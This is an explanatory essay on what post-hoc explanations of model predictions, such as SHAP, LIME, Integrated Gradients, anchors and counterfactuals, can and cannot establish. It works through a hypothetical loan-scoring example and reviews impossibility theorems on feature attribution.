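# Explanations attached to model predictions: what they can and cannot assure

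## Explanations attached to predictions and the claims they might support

A predictive model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It turns the facts of a case into a score or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the name of a disease in a scan. Many models have too many parameters for anyone to trace a prediction by hand, so researchers have built procedures that explain single predictions after they are made. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. The most common kind is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature (each fact that goes into the model) a number for its share in one prediction. LIME and SHAP are the most widely used attribution methods. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) count more than 100,000 citations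 for the pair.

Developers use these methods to find faults in models. Many organisations also attach explanations to live predictions. The essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes the resulting SHAP charts in model documentation and heatmaps beside clinical recommendations, which look like evidence of compliance with transparency rules. An *explanation guard* is an explanation that accompanies each production output as a safeguard, for a person to read or software to check before anyone uses the output. How much protection it gives depends on what an explanation can establish. People seldom rely on an explanation for only one claim. They may take it to show where a score came from, how the model works, or that the score is right.

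### A credit application in production

In a hypothetical example, a loan applicant fills in a lender's online form. The lender's software adds a credit-bureau record, turns everything into a row of features and sends the row to the current version of the model, which estimates the chance of default at 0.80. A second program runs the model again on altered copies of the row and returns an explanation that ranks arrears first and income second, with a number for each. The system then writes a log entry containing the row, the model version, the score, the explanation and the time.

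The score affects the applicant only at this stage. A loan officer may see the score with two coloured bars beside it, and decide. Or an automatic rule may refuse every applicant who scores above 0.40 without human review, perhaps alongside another rule that holds a case back when an unexpected feature heads the list. Or software may turn the top two features into sentences and post them to the applicant, in some places because the law requires reasons. The lender is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the model and answers for its outputs. The officer's screen, the refusal rule and the letter are *downstream applications*, which use those outputs. None of them has access to the model itself, and the applicant, who has the most at stake, receives only the two sentences in the letter.

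To keep the arithmetic in view, let the model use just two facts. It gives these scores:

| | No arrears | Arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable income | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.80 |

One in three applicants has a low income, one in ten has arrears, and the two are statistically independent. The applicant in question has both.

### What each method computes

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a model near one case with a formula short enough to read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) represent the input as a set of features that can be switched on or off, such as the words in a text. They generate many variants with some features off, run the model on each, and fit a weighted sum with few terms to the outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If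 a model labels a patient as having flu, the explanation might show that sneezing and headache counted for the label and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

LIME is appealing largely because it needs no access to the inside of the model. However, the list it produces describes the substitute formula rather than the model itself. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no short sum will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the mismatch on the sampled variants and showing it to the user, but according to *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, practitioners rarely quantify it and the standard chart does not show it.

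SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the score as the payoff. Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the average score when the features in a set $S$ hold the applicant's values and the others vary over a reference population. The share of feature $i$ is then

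$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the average score when feature $i$ is added to those in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's SHAP value is therefore its average contribution over all orderings.

For the lender, the average score over all applicants is 0.20. With the low income known and arrears left to vary, it is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.35. With the arrears known and income left to vary, it is 0.50, and with both known it is 0.80. Two features can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

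$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.35-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.50)=0.225$$

$$\phi_{\text{arrears}}=\tfrac12(0.50-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.35)=0.375$$

The two shares sum to 0.60, the difference between this applicant's 0.80 and the average applicant's 0.20. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has this summing property together with two others. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second is that a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

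Uniqueness does not mean that only one attribution is correct, because the theorem takes $v$ as given, and $v$ depends on a *baseline*, the reference input or population against which the method compares the case. If the baseline is a single borrower with a comfortable income and no arrears, income gets 0.325 while arrears stay at 0.375. If it is a low-income borrower with no arrears, income gets nothing and arrears get 0.50. All of these attributions are correct for the same model and the same applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey this family of methods and judge that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. They add a complication that does not arise for the invented lender. The unknown features can vary over the whole population or only over people who share the known values, and the two versions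 agree only when the features are independent.

Integrated Gradients suits neural networks and other models whose output responds smoothly to the input. It is no use to a lender whose model is a set of decision trees. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, which for pictures may be a black image, travel in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up how steeply the output $F$ responds to each feature along the way:

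$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The shares sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. Measuring only the slope at $x$ would take less computation, but it can understate a feature's contribution where the model's output levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x=1$. That slope makes the feature look almost irrelevant, while integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives the full change of 0.993.

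Integrated Gradients and Shapley averaging can still disagree on a very simple function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley averaging splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

The usual explanation for a prediction about an image is a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes one from a late layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. The method measures how strongly the score for the chosen label depends on each grid, adds up the grids weighted by that measure, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time,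 which software stretches over the picture. A lender might see such a map when checking photographed identity documents. The map shows where the evidence for a label is, but very little about what that evidence is. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map picks out the cat, but Selvaraju and colleagues note that at this resolution it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat".

The last two methods do not return a list of shares. An anchor is an if-then rule under which the prediction almost never changes when the other features do. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define a rule's precision as the share of cases under it that get the same prediction, and its coverage as the share of all cases to which it applies. They set a floor of 95 per cent for precision. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was that a FICO score (a common American credit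 score) of 649 or less gives "Bad Loan". For the invented lender, "low income and arrears" is an anchor for refusal with a precision of 100 per cent, and it covers one applicant in thirty. "Arrears" alone falls far below the floor, with a precision of one third, because the model's score passes 0.40 only when income is also low. When a case is close to the line between two predictions, its anchor can need so many conditions that it nearly restates the case. Ribeiro and colleagues show one with nine conditions.

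A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal is the smallest sufficient change, though Wachter and colleagues think that offering several different changes will often help more, since some facts are easier to alter than others. For the invented applicant, either of two changes would be enough to pass. Without the arrears the score would be 0.30, and with a comfortable income it would be 0.35.

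### The cost of explaining every prediction

Grad-CAM needs only one forward run of the network and part of a backward run. Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 runs, Sundararajan and colleagues estimate. Rawal and colleagues report that, of the sampling methods, SHAP by default makes 500 additional calls to the model for each prediction and LIME makes 5,000. A lender with 10,000 applications a day would need 5 million extra runs a day for SHAP or 50 million for LIME. This may not matter much for a small model on the lender's own machines. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran LIME with 5,000 samples on a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining each prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. For a language model that charges per call, using SHAP's default means paying for 501 calls per prediction instead of one.

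Those 500 calls produce an approximation. The exact formula requires an average score for every subset of the features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Decision trees are an exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Ribeiro and colleagues needed from a few seconds to a few minutes to compute each anchor. The number of calls needed for a counterfactual varies, since the search feeds trial inputs to the model until it finds one that works.

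An operator can reduce the computation by using fewer samples, which makes the explanations noisier, or by explaining only some predictions, which leaves the rest without this safeguard. Rawal and colleagues instead fit one additive model to the predictions already on file and read every explanation from it, with no further calls to the original model. This takes far less computation, but it measures something different, namely how far knowing a feature's value should shift a guess about the model's output. When a diabetes model gave a 30-year-old patient a probability of 0.235, SHAP showed age raising that probability, while the new method showed age lowering it.

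### Faithfulness and plausibility

All these outputs are easy to read, which is both useful and risky. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that much research had conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model arrives at its prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility can be high regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

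In lending, it is very easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. People expect a bank to give reasons like "low income and arrears". If a program printed those words in every refusal letter without consulting the model, most applicants would find them reasonable, and if the model had in fact relied on postcodes, nobody could find that out from the letters. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

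They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from it somewhere, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This seems right, but it requires the operator to report how faithful an explanation is, and few charts include that information. If a bar chart has no stated error, nobody can tell whether it is faithful enough for a particular purpose.

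### Five claims, and the gaps between them

An explanation given to the loan officer, the refusal rule or the applicant may be taken to support five separate claims: provenance, faithfulness, stability, correctness of the prediction, and usefulness to the recipient.

Provenance is the most modest of these claims. The claim is that the stated method, with the stated settings, produced this explanation from this version of the model and this input. Mundane errors can make it fail. The lender might install a new model while the explanation program keeps loading the old one, or the log might omit the baseline, so nobody can tell whether income should have been assigned 0.225 or 0.325.

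Even if every number in the log is correct, an explanation may not be faithful to the model. Suppose the software that writes the letters treats each SHAP value as the amount by which the score would fall if that problem went away. Subtracting 0.375 for the arrears leaves 0.425, and subtracting 0.225 for the income leaves 0.575. Both are above the cut-off of 0.40, so the letter tells the applicant that neither change alone would have been enough. That is false, because either change would have brought the score below the cut-off.

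Stability is the claim that the explanation would hold despite changes that should not matter, such as a few pounds of extra income or a fresh set of random samples. This is a known weakness of LIME. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that its sampling around the input adds uncertainty to the result. But instability can also come from the model being explained. Suppose a larger model is a decision tree that tests for arrears when income is under £30,000 and for length of employment when it is over. Two applicants who earn £29,990 and £30,010 may both score 0.80 and get quite different explanations, both entirely faithful to the model.

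Some published tests would count that difference as proof of unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to an assumption, which they state but do not defend, that a model gives similar answers on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The tree is a counterexample to this assumption. A true explanation of the prediction for one applicant also reveals little about the predictions for similar applicants. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for several classes of model with no limit on complexity, common explanations do not further restrict the pattern of predictions for other inputs.

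A prediction can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful and stable. A claim of correctness means that the prediction is right and rests on proper grounds. SHAP uses the model, the input and the baseline, but not whether the borrower repaid. The other methods also work without the true outcome, so a mistaken prediction gets an explanation as neat as a sound one does. If the credit bureau has filed a stranger's arrears under the applicant's name, the explanation will faithfully list arrears first every time, even though the refusal is a mistake.

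A model can also get most answers right on bad grounds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on messages it had not trained on. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. It was a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. The explanation was useful because it was faithful to a bad model. But the judgement that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism came from a person who knew what the words meant.

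Usefulness is the claim that an explanation helps its recipient decide better or lets them contest the outcome. Wachter and colleagues list three things an applicant may want: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change next time. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to see the arrears on record and recognise that they belong to someone else. To succeed next year, the applicant needs a counterfactual about something they can change. If the refusal is sound and the letter truthfully gives the age of the applicant's oldest account as the main reason, the letter helps the applicant neither contest the refusal nor succeed next year. Likewise, the bars on the officer's screen are not useful if the officer would have refused without them.

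An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model with an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with it because the highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong outputs, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

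Different claims therefore need different evidence. Logs and a repeat run can test provenance. Faithfulness requires mathematical proof or computational tests. In these tests, researchers remove the top features to see whether the score falls, scramble the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, or plant a known shortcut in the training data to see whether the method finds it. Sarpong and Commey give a caution about each test. For example, removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is strange. Repeated runs with new samples, other baselines and nearly identical inputs can test stability, and for some models a proof can settle it. Checking correctness requires repayment records and someone who understands lending. Evidence of usefulness has to come from experiments in which people decide with and without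 explanations, and from records and interviews showing what recipients do with explanations from deployed systems. The law determines what an applicant is entitled to receive. Studies of people cannot replace tests of the model, however. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject improved user performance as a measure, since the punctuation marks would pass that test.

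## Theorems on what an explanation leaves unknown

Suppose the lender's log is in order and every SHAP value in it is exact. The values are then faithful in the narrow sense that they are what the formula gives for this model, applicant and baseline. Most readers want to infer from them how the model would treat a slightly different applicant, or the same applicant next year. Several groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when that inference is sound, and for many common classes of model it is not.

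### Three models and one applicant

Let the lender's model use a single feature, the number of credit cards an applicant holds. It can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the four values are equally common. Three possible models give these chances of default:

| | 0 cards | 1 card | 2 cards | 3 cards | Average | SHAP value at 2 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
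| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

With only one feature, the whole difference between the score and the average score is that feature's SHAP value. An applicant with two cards gets a score of 0.7 and an attribution of +0.2 under both model A and model B, so the refusal letter would be the same. But a third card would raise the score to 0.9 under model A and lower it to 0.3 under model B, in which case the lender using model B would approve the loan.

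Model C gives the same applicant an attribution of zero for credit cards, which means only that the applicant's score equals the average. The number of cards still affects the score. One card fewer would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, and one card more would lower it to 0.4, just low enough to pass.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already published a one-feature example of this. A person's value for the feature is a little above average and its Shapley value is positive, so the person might conclude that increasing the feature would raise the score further, but it would not. They explain that the effect of moving a feature to another particular value is only one of the many contributions that the Shapley formula averages, and nobody can recover that one effect from the average.

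### Why no reading of the attribution helps

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method in a large family can tell model A from model B, however its numbers are read. The family consists of the methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its shares sum to the score minus the baseline average. It is *linear* if the attribution for a sum of models equals the sum of their attributions, so a model that only adds up separate functions of its features can be explained one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

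Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attribution and decides which of two statements is true of the model, for instance that a third card would raise this applicant's score or that it would not. The user may toss a coin to decide. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of answering "it would" across all models in the class for which that is true, and *specificity* is the lowest probability of answering "it would not" across all models in the class for which that is true.

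Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "it would" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. These sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can do better:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

The first assumption is that the class of models is rich enough that a model's scores far from the applicant can change while its scores nearby stay the same. Functions made of sufficiently many straight pieces meet this condition, and neural networks easily do. The second is that the user's question is local, meaning it is about how the model behaves in some neighbourhood of the applicant, while the baseline population extends beyond that neighbourhood.

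Models A and B show why the theorem holds. Both produce the attribution +0.2, so any rule based on the attribution must answer "it would" with the same probability $p$ for each. The rule is then right about model A with probability $p$ and about model B with probability $1-p$, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. The general proof constructs such pairs. It starts with any model whose score rises near the applicant and any model whose score falls there, then changes their scores only outside that neighbourhood, which moves their averages, until the two attributions match. When there are several features, linearity allows this to be done one feature at a time.

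The theorem also covers questions other than the direction of a change. A developer who suspects a spurious feature wants to know whether the model responds to it near a given case, and model C shows how a zero can mislead. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know which changes would secure it, a problem that researchers call *algorithmic recourse*.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, the slope of the score at the applicant's own values, because the gradient is not complete. By definition, a nonzero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough step. But few applicants care about very small steps, and the slope may change sign over a rise in income of several thousand pounds. Completeness is part of the problem here. It makes the shares add up, which people usually like, but it also ties an attribution to the average over the whole baseline population, when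 the question is about what happens close to one person.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

Bilodeau and colleagues judge an attribution by whether it answers a specific question, which they must choose first. Günther and colleagues, in a framework they revised in November 2026, check whether an explanation rules out any pattern of predictions that the prediction alone leaves open, so they don't need to choose a question.

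The recipient starts with some background knowledge about the model, which Günther and colleagues represent as a class of functions $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for case $x_0$ narrows the class to the functions that agree with the model $f$ on that case:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

Learning the explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ narrows it again:

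$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation can make the second set smaller without being informative. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a report that the gradient is zero excludes only trees with a step exactly at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets on a random sample of further applicants, listing every combination of scores that the functions in each set could give those applicants. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples, there is a positive probability that $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ does. It is uninformative if, with probability one, every combination that was possible before remains possible afterwards, as when an explanation is faithful but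 only repeats the score.

By this standard, the +0.2 for the applicant with two cards is informative. Someone who knows that the score is 0.7 and that the four values are equally common can use it to work out that the average is 0.5 and the other three scores sum to 1.3, which rules out three scores of 0.9. The applicant still cannot tell whether a third card would help, which is why Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

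Even this constraint disappears when the feature can take any value in a range, as income roughly can, and the model may be a tree of any depth. For any thousand other applicants and any scores assigned to them, a deep enough tree can give each applicant the assigned score on a narrow part of the income range, and set its scores on the rest of the range so that the average is what the SHAP value requires. A correct SHAP value therefore doesn't limit what those thousand scores could be.

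Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a cap on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with caps on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
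| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a capped slope, if the recipient also learns the score at the counterfactual |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

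The proofs for gradients work by changing the function in a tiny region around $x_0$. For example, the gradient of a linear model, together with one prediction, determines the whole model. But adding wiggles too small to change any prediction noticeably can make the gradient point in any direction, so it no longer provides information about the predictions for other applicants.

The SHAP result for sums of one-feature trees is more surprising because these models should be the method's best case. SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution exactly, minus that contribution's average. But it does so only for a single point, and a deep tree can give an entirely different value at a nearby point.

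A counterfactual explanation reveals more when it is guaranteed to give the nearest change that would alter the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough. If that is the nearest income at which the decision changes, every otherwise identical applicant earning between £30,000 and £45,000 would also have been refused. However, the programs that lenders run search by trial and error and usually cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest change. Without that guarantee, the explanation establishes only the decision at £45,000. Günther and colleagues show a random forest (a model that averages many trees) whose decision flips back a short distance beyond the counterfactual. Under such a model, an applicant who returned with £46,000 could be refused again.

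The anchor results need more cautious interpretation. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted anchors with a precision of 95 per cent. For trees of unlimited depth, such an anchor counts as uninformative, because the exceptions might include every case in any finite sample. Yet predicting the stated decision for a random applicant covered by the rule would be right 95 times in 100. The definition counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss collections of explanations, and leave arguments from high probability to future work. An explanation that proves nothing about other cases may therefore still be useful evidence about them, despite the negative results.

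With that proviso, the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as the anchors do not overlap. A regulator who gathered every SHAP explanation the lender issued in a year still could not rule out with certainty any pattern of scores for other applicants that the predictions alone had left open.

Averages over a whole population are more promising if the population is the right one. SHAP runs the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has, and Günther and colleagues show that its explanations can therefore fail to reflect the model's real behaviour. If two features are always equal in the data, someone can alter the model only where they differ and obtain almost any SHAP values without changing any real prediction. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, address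 this by averaging over an extended population in which the features vary independently, which includes the unrealistic combinations. If a feature's SHAP values are small on average there, the lender can safely drop the feature. This result applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't help the applicant who wants to know about a third card.

### The facts that make an explanation informative

The right-hand column of the table gives the constructive results. An explanation becomes informative when the recipient also knows a fact that limits how the model can behave. That fact may concern the whole model, such as a maximum depth, or it may be local, for example that the gradient stays steady around this applicant, that the anchor has no exceptions, or that no closer counterfactual exists.

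If a model's output is a straight-line function of the number of credit cards, and the average is 1.5 cards, then the SHAP value at two cards is half the slope, because two cards is half a card above the average. An applicant with two cards who knows that the model is a straight line and receives a SHAP value of +0.05 can conclude that each extra card adds 0.10. Without that knowledge, the applicant can't tell from the +0.05 whether another card would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

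The recipient has to know the fact, since $\mathcal F$ represents what the recipient knows. If a lender caps the depth of its trees but does not mention this in its letter, the applicant learns nothing from the cap. A cap can also be too loose to matter. Many credit models add up the outputs of several hundred shallow trees. A sum of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree with a depth of up to 3,000, so it counts as simple under Günther and colleagues' theorem, and its SHAP values count as informative. But their proof relies on a sample with more cases than the tree could have leaves, in this case more than $2^{3000}$, a number with over 900 digits. The theorem addresses whether an explanation reveals anything, and they leave open how much it reveals.

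Günther and colleagues' results apply even when a lender is honest and computes every value exactly, and better wording or a clearer chart cannot supply the missing information. A conflict of interest is a separate problem. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) reports a talk whose speaker saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations when the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's. A company that has refused a loan does not want to help people make minimal changes that get them past the model, and outsiders find it hard to audit the explanations it gives.

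### From the model to the world

People also read explanations as information about the world, such as that having many credit cards leads to default or that a shadow on a scan is the disease. This matters for the claim of correctness, because a prediction rests on proper grounds only if the features behind it bear on the outcome. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines this inference in science, where researchers train a model on a phenomenon and then explain the model to understand the phenomenon.

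Two checks are supposed to support the inference. A model is *reliable* if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is *faithful* if it matches the model. Oh and Jin point out that neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. A scientist who claims to have found a mechanism needs that comparison, and making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful does not provide it.

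Their most concrete case is an experiment by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on images held back from training, but heatmaps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the picture and on laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The researchers confirmed the reliance on markers by swapping them between an image with the disease and one without, which changed the score much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted a printed letter in the same way as a cloudy patch of lung. Telling which one was a real sign of disease required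 knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that model. Oh and Jin then suppose that the misleading feature accompanies the disease everywhere anyone can test, as the patient's posture might. A model that relies on posture and a model that detects the disease would make identical predictions on all the available data, so validation could not distinguish them. A single patient who was ill but lay as healthy patients do would tell them apart, but by hypothesis no such patient ever turns up. Researchers could edit an image to create one, or find a ward that positions all patients alike, but both approaches would draw on knowledge of the disease that came from neither the model nor its explanation.

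Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. It may still compute its answers by a process quite unlike the one that produces the outcomes in the world. Two such models with different internal workings are equally reliable, and each can have a faithful explanation, but at most one of those explanations describes the real mechanism. A scientist who happened to have the model that matches the mechanism would believe something true, but only by luck.

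Models that predict about equally well but work differently are common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that attributions from accurate models of different types, such as trees and linear models, agree less than attributions from models of the same type. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, such as annual income and monthly salary, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. A computer has checked the proof. Equally good models may rely on either feature, so a faithful ranking must put income first for one model and salary first for another. A stable ranking must keep the same order when a lender retrains its model, and a ranking without ties must put one feature ahead of the other. A lender that reads the top feature as the main cause of default may therefore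 have to change its theory of default after retraining, even though nothing about its borrowers has changed.

A faithful attribution can give weight to a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a lender records December pay, which includes a bonus that has nothing to do with repayment, and also records the bonus separately. The best model subtracts the bonus from the pay, so the bonus gets a large weight although it does not predict default by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to suppressors. The large weight on the bonus describes the model accurately and misleads only readers who infer from it that borrowers' bonuses are associated with default.

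Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a model could describe the world if the model's designers built in causal knowledge, so that it could work only through the proper features. But they argue that the explanation would then repeat knowledge the designers had supplied. They also concede that prediction does not require causal knowledge. A lender may treat a reliable score as evidence about repayment without knowing why it works. The lender has less justification for telling an applicant that having fewer cards would make them a safer borrower.

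### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), argues that these methods can contribute to science as one step in a longer process. An explanation suggests a pattern, experts turn the pattern into a hypothesis, and new measurements test it. Oh calls the result *mediated understanding*. The explanation may simplify, provided its users say where it departs from the truth, as scientists do with other idealised models. Oh calls this *bounded factivity*.

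The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on sections of human pancreas. Accounts of the disease usually centre on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters in which the pancreas makes its hormones. Those measurements, rather than the explanations, are the evidence that islets lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

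Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh replies that a model simple enough to read is also an approximation, of the world, and that scientists accept it as one. The comparison is fair for a scientist, but for a loan applicant it overlooks a difference. When a lender uses a readable model, the model itself makes the decision, so it cannot misdescribe that decision in the way a separate approximation can.

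The later paper with Jin is narrower than this defence. It accepts that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can yield candidate hypotheses, but only once someone has compared the explanation with existing theory or can test it independently. Oh's own list of limitations also supports a narrower claim, since the argument relies mainly on one case study and offers no measurable standard for when an approximation is close enough. An explanation guard has the further difficulty that no follow-up study will test the explanation. Klein and colleagues could check theirs against the tissue, whereas a loan officer with a queue of applications treats the explanation as a finding.

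### Worst cases and the models people train

Many practitioners are unmoved by impossibility theorems. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in a newsletter on explainable AI (XAI), criticizes "explainability perfectionism", its term for refusing to rely on any method until someone has defined exactly what it measures. Its author accepts many of the technical criticisms of XAI methods, but mostly as guidance for research. A practitioner who applied this argument to the theorems would object that they concern the worst model in a huge class, which nobody trains.

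Suppose 100 trained models use the number of credit cards. For an applicant with two cards, a third would raise the score in 60 models and lower it in the other 40. Always guessing "raise" would be right for 60 models. If the attribution is positive in 50 of the 60 and negative in 30 of the 40, guessing by its sign would be right for 80, which is a large improvement. Yet this rule looks worse than tossing a coin by Bilodeau and colleagues' measure. Its sensitivity and specificity are both zero because each group contains at least one model on which it always fails.

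Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure the improvement. They value an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve a stated decision. They first calculate the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation. They then estimate how much of that value a person's own judgement does not already capture, and how much people gain in practice from receiving the explanation. In the invented example, going by the sign gains 20 percentage points over the best guess without it. If all 100 models had given +0.2, the gain would be zero, however often "raise" was right.

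The 80 right answers were an assumption, however, and the evidence from real models is less encouraging. Even Oh, who defends post-hoc methods, reads Bilodeau and colleagues' empirical work as showing that general-purpose methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be less reliable than methods designed for one task. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined 23,459 people to whom a trained tree model had given an unfavourable prediction. SHAP and LIME often highlighted features that these people could not use to get a better one.

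The proofs of Günther and colleagues are more open to the complaint, because they alter functions on regions as small as necessary, and ordinary training has no reason to produce exactly those alterations. But the recipient of a letter cannot see whether the model is smooth or jagged, and the random forest whose decision flipped was an ordinary kind of model. Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong lead wastes an afternoon.

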